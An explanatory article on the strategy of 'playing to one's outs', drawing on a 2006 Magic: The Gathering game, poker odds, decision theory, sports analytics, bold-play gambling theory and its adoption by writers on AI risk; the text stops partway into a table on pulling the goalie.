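# Playing to one's outs: acting on the remaining ways to win when defeat is likely

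## What the advice says and where it comes from

Playing to one's outs is strategic advice from card games. An out is a possible development, such as a card still to come, that would turn a losing position into a winning one. Players who play to their outs choose the move that gives them the best chance of winning, even when another move would bring surer but smaller gains. Poker players routinely count outs, and players of the trading card game Magic: The Gathering use the phrase as a rule for games they are losing. Since 2022, some writers on AI risk have also adopted it because they think humanity is in a losing position.

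### The game in Honolulu

Magic players usually explain the idea with one game from Pro Tour Honolulu, a professional tournament that MTG Wiki's *Craig Jones* dates to 3–5 March 2006. Craig Jones of England played Olivier Ruel of France in the semifinals, and the match went to a fifth and deciding game.

In Magic, two players each start with 20 life, draw a card each turn from a shuffled deck, and lose if their life reaches zero. Creatures stay on the table and can attack turn after turn, while most other attacking cards work only once. Jones had one card left in hand, a single-use card called Char, which deals four damage to a creature or player and two to the person who casts it.

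In *Playing From Behind*, Davis describes a game between Ruel and Jones. Ruel had seven life and no cards in hand, but he controlled the table. Jones had six life and a single creature. Ruel was attacking with his best creature, Hand of Cruelty, and a Spirit that Jones could not block. Hand of Cruelty would deal two damage and the Spirit one.

The natural play was to kill Hand of Cruelty with Char. Jones would then take two damage from Char and one from the Spirit, leaving him at three life and Ruel at seven. Instead, he let both creatures through and fell to three. At the end of Ruel's turn he aimed Char at Ruel, leaving Ruel at three and himself at one. Ruel's next attack would kill him. Jones had one draw before then, and he needed it to be Lightning Helix, which deals three damage.

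Jones drew Lightning Helix and beat Olivier Ruel in the semifinal, then lost the final. According to Snyder's *Char To The Face*, the semifinal win earned him $16,000 more than a loss would have, and players still speak of the "$16,000 Lightning Helix". Snyder also writes that the commentator Mike Flores had argued during the game for killing the creature. Jones said that this "merely delays Olivier's victory for a turn" and that he was surprised anyone had thought otherwise.

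Davis puts the chance of missing the draw at more than 90%. The chance of drawing a card is the number of copies left in the deck divided by the number of cards left. Star City Games' *Limiting Chance* gives the example of one copy among 28 cards, a 3.6% chance, and notes that two or three copies double or triple it. Jones writes in his tournament report, *The $16,000 Lightning Helix*, that a deck like his never runs less than "the full burn package of Char and Helix", and the rules allow at most four copies of a card. If all four Helixes had still been among, say, 45 undrawn cards, he would have had a 9% chance of drawing one. Any copy he had drawn earlier would have lowered that chance.

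So the right play lost at least nine times in ten, but the argument for it is that the alternative was even worse. If Jones had killed the creature, Ruel would have been on seven life, and a Lightning Helix would have brought him only to four. According to Davis, Jones would then have needed at least one more damage spell to survive for a turn or two, followed by a creature good enough to take over the game, while Ruel drew nothing useful. Suppose, for illustration, that each of those three had an independent one-in-three chance. All three would happen together once in 27 games, or 3.7% of the time. A line made of individually plausible steps can therefore be less likely to succeed than a single 9% draw.

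A strategy column from Wizards of the Coast, Magic's publisher, makes the stronger claim that the defensive play would have delayed defeat by a few turns, but Jones "would've lost the game regardless". Davis's version is easier to defend and still supports the advice. It requires only that the defensive play had a smaller chance of winning than the alternative.

Jones's play should be judged by its chances at the time, not by its success. Davis remarks that if Jones had missed, nobody would have noticed and his tournament would have ended there. Famous comebacks come from the small share of games in which the player drew the needed card, so they are a poor guide to how often such plays work.

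### Counting outs

The arithmetic is simplest in poker. In Texas hold 'em, each player holds two private cards and shares five that the dealer turns up in stages. Suppose a player holds two hearts, and two of the first three shared cards are hearts. A fifth heart would complete a flush, five cards of one suit, which would probably win. The player has seen five of the 52 cards, including four of the 13 hearts, so nine of the 47 unseen cards are hearts. Those nine are the outs, and the probability that the next card is one of them is 9/47, about 19%. With two cards to come, the chance of at least one heart is 35%.

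A player who has misjudged a hand may still have outs. A columnist in Card Player's *Jack Binion World Poker Open* describes bluffing with one card to come and being called by an opponent with a better hand. He still had eight outs among the 44 cards that were not in either player's hand or on the table, an 18% chance. He had followed the poker champion Doyle Brunson's rule that a bluffer should always have an out. By his own account, he had misread his opponent and bet wrongly, and the outs were his only remaining way to win.

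Gamblers often express the same chance as odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Nine cards complete the flush and 38 do not, so the odds are 9 to 38, or about 0.24. Even odds, 1 to 1, correspond to a probability of 50%.

A bet's value depends on the size of the prizes as well as the chance of winning them, so players use expected value, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. A poker lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a player who is sure of $2 and has a 20% chance of first place, which would add $3, and a 29% chance of second, which would add $1. The expected value is 2 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.29 × 1 = $2.89, the average payoff over many tournaments played from that position. When there is only one prize and coming close earns nothing, expected value is the prize times the chance of winning it, so the move with the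 best chance of winning also has the highest expected value.

Wizards of the Coast defines an out as any "card or situation" that must turn up for the player to win, which can include an opponent's blunder. The publisher also argues for playing to an out when there is only one, using the example of a player who can recover only by drawing End Hostilities, a card that destroys every creature on the table. The player can carry on as usual or prepare for the card, for instance by keeping one creature in hand and sacrificing another to preserve their life total.

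| | End Hostilities does not come | End Hostilities comes |
|---|---|---|
| Player carries on as usual | Loses | Levels the table, but at low life, and probably still loses |
| Player prepares for the card | Loses | Levels the table with more life and a creature in reserve, and probably wins |

Preparing for the card a player needs makes no difference if the card doesn't come, and greatly improves the chance of winning if it does. Decision theorists say that preparing dominates not preparing, because it does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. Preparing is therefore the better choice however rare the card is. If the player has a 10% chance of drawing the card, and would then win 30% of the time unprepared and 60% of the time prepared, preparing raises the overall chance of winning from 3% to 6%.

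The argument depends entirely on the first column. If the player could also win without End Hostilities, holding a creature back to prepare for it might give up some of those wins. Wizards of the Coast concedes that a position with exactly one route to victory is rare, and that with several routes a player has to ask how likely each one is. If Jones's defensive play had any chance of winning, his decision was of this harder kind, and he had to compare two small probabilities.

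### Why survival tempts players

Even experienced players get this wrong. In *Midgame Week*, a series of lessons from the makers of the digital card game Hearthstone, tournament player Jace "DrJikininki" Garthright says that all players drift towards plays that look safer, such as using up their creatures against the opponent's "to live for an extra turn". The lesson's point is that delaying a loss is very different from winning.

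Players choose the safe play partly out of habit. It is usually correct in an even game, and Davis observes that killing creatures and then adding one's own "feels" like normal Magic. But a player who is well behind will usually lose by playing normally. The safe play is also attractive because killing Hand of Cruelty immediately removes a dangerous creature, while the defeat it leads to is some turns away. If the player aims Char at the opponent instead, defeat will probably come on the very next turn, when everyone can see who caused it.

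An extra turn can still be worth having because it brings another draw. If Jones could have held Ruel off for one more turn with everything else unchanged, two draws would have given him about a 17% chance of a Helix instead of 9%. But the only card that could delay Ruel was Char, and Jones needed Char's four damage to make a Helix lethal. Using Char to survive would have given him more draws, but a Helix would no longer have won the game. Playing to survive usually has this problem, because the player uses up resources needed to win while the opponent, who is already ahead, also gets the extra turns.

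This advice recommends risk only when it improves the chance of winning. Davis says that players should always look to make the safer play when they can, and save the desperate play for positions where the safer one loses. Hearthstone's *Watch Well Played* describes a similar choice from a 2018 tournament in Germany. Linh "Seiko" Nguyen, who was close to losing, passed up a line that would only have put him "on life support" and set himself up for one particular draw.

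### From the card table to AI risk

In April 2022, Jeffrey Ladish, who writes on the dangers of AI, applied the Magic phrase to AI risk in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He was answering a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the same dangers, who had argued that humanity would very probably not survive advanced AI and had proposed "death with dignity" as the attitude to take. Ladish credits the alternative to Eli Rose, who had brought up the Magic strategy in a conversation about that post. Much like the card players, Ladish says that someone who is losing is tempted to limit the losses and take what gains there are, which almost always fails from far enough behind. He recommends working out which future events would still allow a win and planning for one of them, even an unlikely one.

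An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at nearly all kinds of intellectual work.

Ladish also adopts Yudkowsky's aim of maximising humanity's "log odds" of survival. Log odds are the logarithm of the odds, so in base 2 a probability *p* has log odds of log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*)) bits. The flush draw, at odds of 9 to 38, has log odds of about −2.1 bits, and an even chance has log odds of zero. Adding one bit doubles the odds, but how much this changes the probability depends heavily on the starting point.

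| Chance before | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 19.1% | 32.1% | 13.0 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Switching from probability to log odds doesn't change which of two actions with known chances of success is better, because log odds rise whenever probability rises. It does change how large an improvement looks. A step from 0.1% to 0.2% and a step from 50% to 67% are each about one bit, although with a single prize at stake the second adds roughly 170 times as much expected value. Log odds can make progress visible to people who think their chances are very low, but they don't change how much that progress is worth.

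Four years later, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gave the most general statement of the advice in *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (August 2026), part of his case for raising human intelligence. Benson-Tilsen, who writes online as TsviBT, worked on AI alignment before turning to human genetics. He uses "AGI" in a stronger sense than usual, to mean a system that can improve itself and would probably take over the world soon after its creation. He states his rule without mentioning AI or cards: people in a dire situation who want to win should resist "incremental tractable gains that don't actually increase the chances of overall success". They should aim at paths that lead all the way to success, even if each is unlikely on its own, and put themselves in a position to use such a path if it opens.

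Jones's game fits the rule closely. Removing Hand of Cruelty was the tractable gain because he could be certain of it, but it would have done little or nothing for his chance of reaching the final. Casting Char at Ruel instead put him in a position to use a Helix if he drew one.

Benson-Tilsen's wording is narrower than the slogan, because he objects only to small gains that don't improve the chance of overall success. Outside a card game, it can be hard to tell whether a particular gain improves that chance. The rule also assumes that people are "trying to be strategic about winning" and that only full success counts. Jones could take this for granted in a card game, where a player who loses at one life and a player who loses at ten have both lost.

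## Checking that only the final outcome counts

Outside games, a narrow defeat is often better than a heavy one, so anyone applying the advice there has to check that it suits the situation. Writing out the argument step by step makes it clearer what to check.

### Lost, won and open states

Decision theorists set out a choice as a table, a method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* traces through the work of the American statistician Leonard Savage. One side lists the acts a person could choose, the other lists the possible states of the world, and each cell holds the outcome of that act in that state. States are facts the person is unsure of and cannot control. For Jones, they were the possible orders of the undrawn cards, and the shuffle had settled the actual order before he chose.

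If only winning and losing count, the states fall into three groups. In some the person loses whatever they do, and in some they win whatever they do. The rest are open states, in which the choice at hand still decides between winning and losing. An act's chance of winning is therefore the probability of the states won regardless, plus the probability of the open states in which that act wins. The first part is the same for every act, so it drops out when comparing two acts A and B:

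P(win with A) − P(win with B) = P(only A wins) − P(only B wins)

Only open states appear on the right-hand side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candidate is trailing in a two-way election and can run a cautious or a bold campaign.

| State | Probability | Vote share if cautious | Vote share if bold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing disturbs the race | 60% | 46% | 40% | Loses either way |
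| Undecided voters drift towards her | 5% | 51% | 48% | Wins only if cautious |
| Her main issue dominates the news | 15% | 49% | 53% | Wins only if bold |
| A scandal hits her opponent | 20% | 57% | 54% | Wins either way |

The cautious campaign gets more votes in three of the four states, which have a combined probability of 85%, and a higher average share of the vote, 48.9% against 45.2%. But it wins only 25% of the time, while the bold campaign wins 35% of the time. The six extra points that caution brings in the first state and the three in the last don't change who takes office.

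If the first state had a probability of 79% and the last only 1%, her chances would fall to 6% with caution and 16% with boldness. The gap would still be ten points, so she should still choose the bold campaign. The table assumes that her choice doesn't affect which state comes about. If bold campaigning could put her issue in the news, she would have to redefine the states, for example as "her issue would dominate the news if she pushed it".

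This argument applies even when the person isn't losing. Wizards of the Coast (2015) likewise advises a player who is ahead, and whose opponent can recover only by drawing End Hostilities, to play as though the card is coming, because the game is won anyway if it doesn't. A player who is far behind has more lost states to set aside and more chances to waste effort improving them.

### The sure-thing principle

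Savage made this way of reasoning a foundation of his theory of rational choice in 1954. His example was a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next presidential election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would. He should therefore buy it without knowing who will win. Savage called this the sure-thing principle and wrote that he knew of no other principle of decision, outside logic, that "finds such ready acceptance".

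Liu (2017), in *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2*, proves that the formal version in Savage's theory is stronger than the businessman example. Under this version, if two acts have the same consequences outside some event, only their consequences within that event should determine which is better. Playing to one's outs relies on the formal version, with the open states as the event.

The best-known challenge to it is a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais put forward in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, many people take a sure $2,400 over a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When a 66% chance of nothing replaces the 66% chance of $2,400 in both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble. They break Savage's rule, because the part that changed was identical in both options. But the puzzle needs three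 different prizes. If winning and losing are the only outcomes and the odds are known, each option is just a chance of winning, and there is little reason to choose the smaller chance.

People break Savage's rule more often when they don't know the odds. Esponda and Vespa (2023), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, repeated a classic test by Daniel Ellsberg in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or blue in unknown proportions. Participants chose twice whether to bet on red or yellow for a $10 prize. In the first question a blue ball paid $10 whichever bet they had made, and in the second it paid nothing either way. Blue was therefore a won state in the first question and a lost state in the second, while red and yellow were open in both. By Savage's rule each person should have made the same bet twice, but 51% bet on yellow in the first question and red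 in the second, and another 7% switched the other way.

The usual explanation is that people like to know their odds. Betting on yellow in the first question wins with exactly 60 of the 90 balls, and betting on red in the second wins with exactly 30. Esponda and Vespa found that much of the inconsistency came from a failure to think the choice through rather than from a considered preference for known odds. When they asked people to choose assuming the ball was not blue, the inconsistencies fell by about half.

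Another of their tasks shows the mistake more plainly. An urn holds seven white balls and three black ones, and a computer draws one unseen. The participant and two automated voters then vote on its colour, and the participant earns $5 if the majority is right. If the ball is white, both automated voters choose white; if it is black, one chooses white and the other black. The participant's vote decides the result only when the ball is black, so voting black wins every time, while voting white wins 70% of the time. A substantial share of participants still voted white, the more likely colour.

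Explaining to people that their choice mattered only in certain states brought no statistically significant improvement, though the test had only 71 participants. Asking them to imagine that they were already in one of those states and choose from there helped more. A player does the same when preparing for End Hostilities as though it were coming.

### When the margin matters

The candidate's table works because 49% of the vote is worth no more to her than 40%. More generally, the argument requires the payoff to depend only on whether she reaches the goal. A large loss must be no worse for her than a narrow one, and the resources she spends must have no better use elsewhere.

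Baseball has situations in which the margin doesn't matter. If the score is tied when the home team bats in the ninth, the last scheduled inning, its first run ends the game. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for Their Investigation* (Baumer, Matthews and Nguyen, 2023) considers a home team in this position with runners on first and third base and nobody out. In records from 1959 and 1960, teams with those runners and nobody out scored at least once 87% of the time. If the fielding side deliberately walks the batter to first base, the bases are full, and it becomes easier to get a runner out at home. The batting side's expected runs rise from 1.94 to 2.22, but its chance of scoring at all falls to 82%. On these figures, the fielding side should allow the walk, since the first run already loses the game. The records cover only 119 innings with runners on first and third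 and 92 with the bases full, so the five-point difference could be chance, but expected runs and the chance of scoring at least once are still different quantities.

Football has the opposite case. At the 2026 World Cup, eight of the twelve third-placed teams went through to the knockout stage, and goal difference separated teams level on points. A team losing 1–0 near the end of its last group match might estimate that it would go through 95% of the time after a draw, 50% after a 1–0 defeat and 20% after a 2–0 defeat. If sending everyone forward gives it a 15% chance of equalising and a 35% chance of conceding again, its chance of going through falls to 46%, so it should accept the 1–0 defeat. Qualifying is still an all-or-nothing aim, but a player who thinks only about the result of the match will wrongly choose to attack.

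The condition on resources does not hold in a repeated game. The poker player in the earlier example, with nine outs and a 19% chance of completing a flush on the next card, may have to pay $50 for a chance at a $100 pot. If there is no further betting, calling loses about $21 on average, so the player should fold and keep the money for later hands. On the last hand of a winner-takes-all event, where folding would mean elimination, the same player should call. Wizards of the Coast allows only two reasons for conceding a game of Magic early, and both come from outside that game. A player may concede to save time or to hide information from an opponent they will play again.

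Some losses can also be made smaller, and doing so has value even when it doesn't prevent the loss. Suppose a flood will do $100 million of damage to a town unless its wall holds. Without sandbags, the wall will fail. The town has enough sandbags either to give the wall a 10% chance of holding or to protect the hospital for certain, saving $20 million. Strengthening the wall would save only $10 million on average, so the town should protect the hospital. The wall would be the better choice only if the sandbags gave it more than a 20% chance of holding.

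### The logistic success curve

As the earlier table of log odds showed, doubling the odds adds far more to an even chance than to a tiny one. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI-risk organisation he co-founded, explains this with an S-shaped curve. In the dialogue, an investor in a badly run drone company hopes that good advice could raise its chance of building a secure product from 0% to 10%. A security expert replies that effort multiplies the odds and doesn't add percentage points. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, advice that multiplies the odds of success by five brings them to 200,000 to 1, and the chance still rounds to 0.0%. The same multiplication would raise a 15% chance to 47%.

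If *x* is the log odds in bits, the chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 2^(−*x*))

Plotting this against *x* gives the logistic success curve, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Its slope is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), so it is about 250 times as steep at a 50% chance as at a 0.1% chance.

Open states explain why the curve has this shape. Suppose a project succeeds if its preparation reaches a required level that nobody knows exactly. Raising preparation from 3 to 4 changes the result only if the required level lies between 3 and 4. If most plausible estimates are close to that range, the improvement has a good chance of deciding the result. If most are around 20, it will almost certainly make no difference, even though the work is just as good.

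Sport offers some evidence for the curve. Baumer and colleagues describe the Bradley–Terry model, a common method of predicting contests, in which the log odds of one player beating another equal the difference in their abilities. They fit it to matches among five leading men's tennis players from 2014 to 2018, and it gives Roger Federer a 77% chance of beating Rafael Nadal. In the model, one more unit of ability would raise an evenly matched player's chance of winning from 50% to 73%, but would raise the chance of someone five units behind from 0.7% to only 1.8%. However, the five players are too closely matched to test the flat ends of the curve. For a project attempted only once, there may be no data at all, and the real curve could jump suddenly where one discovery solves the problem. Yudkowsky argues for the curve's general shape in his dialogue, using illustrative numbers.

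His security expert concludes that people sometimes have to give up on what they can't save. That follows if the same effort would achieve more elsewhere. But someone with nothing else to work on should still prefer odds of 200,000 to 1 over 1,000,000 to 1 if the effort has no downside.

### Steps that only matter together

A useful step can also look pointless on the flat part of the curve. Suppose a project has a 0.1% chance of success, and three separate improvements would each multiply its odds by ten.

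| Improvements made | Chance of success | Gain from the latest one, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | – |
| One | 1.0% | 0.9 |
| Two | 9.1% | 8.1 |
| Three | 50.0% | 40.9 |

Someone who considers one improvement alone will value it at 0.9 points, but it adds 40.9 if the other two also happen. Its average value depends on how likely the others are. It is 14.5 points if each of them has an independent 50% chance of happening, and 2.6 if each has a 10% chance.

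Ladish relies on this when he says that any workable plan for surviving advanced AI will probably need several things to go right. He thinks it is reasonable to pick one of them and start work, even if the rest are unlikely to come together in time. The table supports his reasoning as long as people estimate the chance of the other steps honestly. It also shows why the contributions can't be added together. If the people behind the three improvements each claimed 40.9 points, they would claim 123 points in total for a rise of 50.

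### When a win costs too much

In many games the worst win is better than the best loss, but a commenter on Ladish's post doubted that this is true of life. For example, a litigant who spends $300,000 to win a $200,000 claim ends up worse off than one who drops the case on the first day.

The commenter's example was a drastic action that would improve humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI. The action might be worth a lot of pain if it improved the chance by 2%, but perhaps not if it improved it by only 0.02%. Someone whose only goal is to "win if possible", and who has no better out, would take it in both cases. Ladish had said in the post that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work. The commenter objected that when every plan has a low chance, the relevant question is whether the plans with the highest chance are among the crazy ones.

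The commenter is right that the simple argument ignores what people give up to make the attempt. If they give it up whether or not they succeed, the attempt is worthwhile only when the gain in the chance of winning, multiplied by the value of winning, exceeds the value of what they give up. If the percentages are percentage points, a gain of 2 points justifies giving up at most a fiftieth of the value of winning, and a gain of 0.02 points justifies at most a five-thousandth. Ranking the outs therefore isn't enough to show whether the best one is worth trying.

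The reply that winning matters more than any harm suffered in trying conflicts with an axiom of standard decision theory called continuity. If a person would rather lose with little harm than lose with great harm, then at some small enough chance of winning they should prefer the loss with little harm to an attempt that risks great harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, accepting a tiny chance of being killed by a car, even though many of them at first reject the axiom and say they would never risk their lives for $10.

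There is disagreement about how much to give up for a better chance. In the standard theory, a gain of two percentage points is worth the same whether it raises the chance from 0% to 2% or from 50% to 52%. *Gambling with Death* (Stefánsson, 2017) argues that this is too strict for life-and-death gambles, and that the value of a change in risk can reasonably depend on the starting risk. If so, two people with the same odds and the same goal could reasonably disagree about what a small improvement is worth.

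### Questions for a real case

- What exactly counts as winning? If the current contest is part of a larger one, as a group match is, the larger one sets the goal.
- Would a narrow loss be better than a heavy one, for the person choosing or for anyone else? If so, how much better?
- If the attempt stopped today, where would the time and money go, and what would they achieve there?
- Which states are already won or lost whatever one does? Suppose the real one is among the rest: which act looks best then?
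- What else has to go right for this step to matter, and how likely is it without any help?
- What would the most expensive acceptable win look like, and is it really better than the cheapest loss?

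## How much risk to accept when behind

When only reaching the goal counts, someone who is behind may do better with a plan that gives a worse result on average. How much worse it can afford to be depends on how widely its results vary. Statisticians measure this spread with the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a result and the average, or mean. Its square is the variance. If a result is the sum of many small, independent events, its possible values approximately follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and the chance of reaching a target depends on a single number:

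*z* = (target − mean) / standard deviation

The chance is 50% when *z* is 0, 16% when it is 1, 2.3% when it is 2 and 0.13% when it is 3. A plan improves if its mean moves closer to the target. It also improves if its spread grows, as long as the mean falls short of the target.

Suppose a player can follow a safe plan, with a mean of 4 points and a standard deviation of 2, or a risky one, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 6.

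| Points needed | Chance with the safe plan | Chance with the wild plan |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69% | 31% |
| 5 | 31% | 20% |
| 6 | 16% | 16% |
| 8 | 2.3% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 0.13% | 4.8% |

A player who needs 10 points is about 35 times as likely to get them with the wild plan, even though it scores four fewer points on average. For that player, the wild plan would still match the safe one if its mean fell to −8. A player who needs five points does better with the safe plan, despite expecting to fall short. The two plans are equally good at six points, well above the safe plan's mean, because the wild plan's wider spread first has to make up for its lower average. A gamble that lowers the average score is therefore justified only when the player is far enough behind.

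### A rule for underdogs

The physicist Brian Skinner turned this reasoning into a rule for sport. As Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, points out, both sides' scores vary, so what matters is the difference between them. If the two scores are independent, their variances add up, and a team should choose the strategy with the highest value of

*Z* = (own mean − opponent's mean) / √(own variance + opponent's variance)

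*Z* is negative for an underdog, and a larger spread brings it closer to zero.

His main example comes from basketball, where long-range shots are worth three points and closer shots are worth two. A team makes 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots. Its opponent takes only two-point shots and makes 55% of them. Switching to three-point shots lowers the team's average from 1 point per possession to 0.9 but raises the variance of its score by about 90%. Setting the two values of *Z* equal shows that the team should switch when its deficit exceeds 0.39 points for each possession it has left.

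With 20 possessions left, that is a deficit of about eight points. A team four points down has roughly a 17% chance of winning if it sticks to two-point shots and 15% if it switches. At 15 points down, switching nearly doubles the chance of winning, from about 0.35% to 0.62%, but the team will still almost certainly lose, and usually by more.

Defenders can easily prepare for a team that takes only long shots. Skinner accounts for this by lowering a shot's success rate as the team uses it more often. If the rate for three-point shots starts at 50% and drops by four percentage points for every tenth of the team's shots taken from long range, the best share of three-point shots over a long game is about 21%. That share should rise when the team is well behind with little time left, but it no longer jumps from none to all.

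An underdog can also gain from a shorter game. Each extra possession adds to the stronger side's expected lead, while the random variation in the margin grows only with the square root of the number of possessions. If the two teams in Skinner's example are level and take only two-point shots, the weaker one has about a 36% chance of winning with 25 possessions left for each side and 24% with 100 left, ignoring ties. It could therefore benefit from using up the clock, but a team that is behind also needs possessions to catch up. With 50 possessions left for each side, stalling would slightly help the weaker team if it were four points down and slightly hurt it if it were five down.

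The normal approximation works badly when success depends on one rare event. Skinner considers an American football team whose options include a 10-yard pass that works 25% of the time and a "Hail Mary", a 50-yard pass that works 2% of the time. If the team needs 50 yards in ten plays, the approximation gives short passes a 3.4% chance of success and Hail Marys 3.5%. The exact chances are 8% for completing at least five short passes and 18% for completing at least one Hail Mary. The approximation understates both chances, but the Hail Mary's by more, so it is safer for players who are counting on a single card or breakthrough to calculate its probability directly.

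### Bold play in an unfavourable game

A gambler who can choose the size of every bet has a harder problem, which Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage solved in a 1965 book. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* explains their result using a game called red-and-black. On each bet, the gambler stakes any amount up to all she has. She wins that amount with probability *p* and loses it with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. She keeps betting until she reaches a fixed target or has nothing left.

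Under bold play, she stakes everything she has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Let *F*(*x*) be her chance of success when she holds a fraction *x* of the target. With half the target or less, she must win the next bet to survive, and winning doubles her money. With more than half, a win finishes the job and a loss leaves her with 2*x* − 1. So

*F*(*x*) = *p* × *F*(2*x*) if *x* is at most ½

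*F*(*x*) = *p* + *q* × *F*(2*x* − 1) if *x* is at least ½

where *F*(0) = 0 and *F*(1) = 1. A gambler with one eighth of the target needs three wins in a row, so *F*(⅛) = *p*³. With three eighths, she stakes it all and hopes to reach six eighths, then stakes only two eighths. If she loses that bet, she still has half the target and one more chance. Her overall chance is *p*² + *p*²*q*.

An American roulette wheel has 18 red pockets out of 38, so a bet on red wins 47.4% of the time. A gambler who starts with one eighth of the target has these chances:

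| Stake on each bet, as a share of the target | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|
| One eightieth | 0.04% |
| One fortieth | 1.0% |
| One sixteenth | 5.3% |
| One eighth | 8.4% |
| Bold play | 10.6% |

The casino's advantage explains the pattern. On average the gambler loses 2/38, or 5.3%, of every dollar she stakes. Measured as a share of the target, her expected final fortune equals her chance of success, because she ends with either the whole target or nothing. Therefore

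chance of success = starting share − 5.3% × expected total staked

Bold play takes fewer than two bets on average, totalling 36% of the target, and lowers her chance of success from 12.5% in a fair game to 10.6%. With stakes of one eightieth of the target, she makes about 189 bets on average, totalling 2.4 times the target, and the casino's share of those bets removes almost her entire chance. Small bets repeatedly expose her money to bad odds, even though they feel cautious because no single loss hurts much.

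Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play when *p* is ½ or less. In his version of the proof, Siegrist first shows that a strategy is optimal if a gambler can never improve on it by making one different bet and then returning to it. He then checks this condition for bold play, starting with fortunes of 0 and 1, then halves, quarters, eighths and so on. Because *F* has no jumps, the result also holds for every fortune in between.

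Other strategies can do equally well, so the theorem doesn't require the largest possible bet every time. A gambler with three eighths of the target could first aim for one half, staking one eighth and, if she loses, the two eighths she has left. If she reaches one half, she stakes everything on a final bet. Her chance of reaching the target is again *p*² + *p*²*q*, although her first bet is only a third as large.

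### Where the result fails

Bold play is a poor strategy when the odds favour the gambler. If she won 20 bets in 38 instead of 18, and started with one eighth of her target, bold play would reach the target 14.6% of the time, while betting one eightieth of the target each time would reach it 65% of the time. Siegrist shows that betting the minimum is optimal when the odds favour her, and that with no minimum she can get as close to certain success as she likes by making her bets small enough. In a perfectly fair game, all the strategies in the table succeed 12.5% of the time.

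The patient strategy needs many bets. A gambler with one eighth of the target and time for only three bets has to stake everything each time, even with the odds in her favour, because smaller stakes can't reach the target in time. How much risk to accept when behind therefore depends on whether repeated small efforts gain or lose ground on average, and whether there is time to repeat them. For unfavourable games with continuous play, *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time* proves that bold play is still optimal when playing time is limited.

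Limits on the size of a bet can also make bold play fail. Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972), in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*, found the first examples, and Schweinsberg (2004), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, gives an intuitive explanation. Suppose the limit is 30% of the target and the gambler has 49%. Playing boldly, she stakes 30% and, if she loses, has 19% left. Three wins would then take her to 38%, 68% and 98%, so she would need a fourth. If she stakes only 29% at first, a loss leaves her with 20%, and three wins take her to 40%, 70% and 100%. When wins are rare, keeping that one percent helps more than betting it. Schweinsberg proves that if the limit is an irrational fraction of the target, bold play is not the best strategy for some starting fortunes. It remains optimal if the limit is the target divided by a whole number, such as a third or a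 quarter of the target.

Bold play can remain optimal even when the target moves away. In *On Optimality of Bold Play for Primitive Casinos*, Chen, Shepp and colleagues (2005) imagine a man who has $20,000, owes a loan shark $100,000, and will be killed at dawn unless he pays in full. His debt grows by a fixed percentage with every bet he makes. If a winning bet pays the same amount as the stake, bold play is still optimal. If it pays more, bold play can fail, but only when the debt grows very fast. In a casino that pays three times the stake, bold play is known to fail only when the debt grows by more than a third with each bet.

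These exceptions concern the best way to bet once the gambler has decided to play. None of them makes many small bets a good way to reach a distant target at bad odds. Schweinsberg also mentions a result that matters more outside casinos. Dubins showed that bold play need not be optimal if the chance of winning a bet depends on how much money the gambler has. For example, a company with more cash may be able to hire better people and so improve its odds. A small early gain could then be worth more than the red-and-black model allows.

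### Replacing the goalkeeper

Ice hockey coaches face a similar choice with a clock running. A losing team can "pull the goalie", replacing its goalkeeper with a sixth attacker. This makes the team more likely to score but leaves its own net empty. In *Pulling the Goalie*, Asness and Brown (2018) used data from the 2015–16 National Hockey League season to calculate when a coach should do this.

In their model, each side has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds while both goalkeepers are on the ice. Once the losing team removes its goalkeeper, its own chance rises to 1.97% and its opponents' to 4.30%, so it concedes, on average, more than two goals for each one it scores. Losing by two goals usually leaves a team no worse off in the league table than losing by one, but a coach who cared about the average goal difference should never remove the goalkeeper.

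Let *V*(*d*, *t*) be the value of having a goal difference of *d* with *t* seconds left, provided the coach makes the best choices from then on. For a team one goal down, the two options are worth

Goalkeeper on: 0.0065 × *V*(0, *t* − 10) + 0.0065 × *V*(−2, *t* − 10) + 0.9870 × *V*(−1, *t* − 10)

Goalkeeper off: 0.0197 × *V*(0, *t* − 10) + 0.0430 × *V*(−2, *t* − 10) + 0.9373 × *V*(−1, *t* − 10)

Asness and Brown start with what each score is worth at the end of the game and work backward in ten-second steps. At each step, they calculate each score's value, assuming the coach takes the better option.

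How much risk a trailing team should accept depends on how much time is left. With one minute left, removing the goalkeeper raises its chance of scoring the next goal before time runs out from about 4% to 10%. With 20 minutes left, removing the goalkeeper lowers that chance from 40% to 31%. When there is plenty of time, someone will probably score, so the team should keep an even chance of scoring first. Near the end, the most likely result is that nobody scores and the team loses.

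Asness and Brown published two sets of recommendations. The sports statistician Michael Lopez found that the scoring rates in their March 2018 draft were too low. The widely cited times come from their October 2018 revision.

| | March draft | October revision |
|---|---|---|
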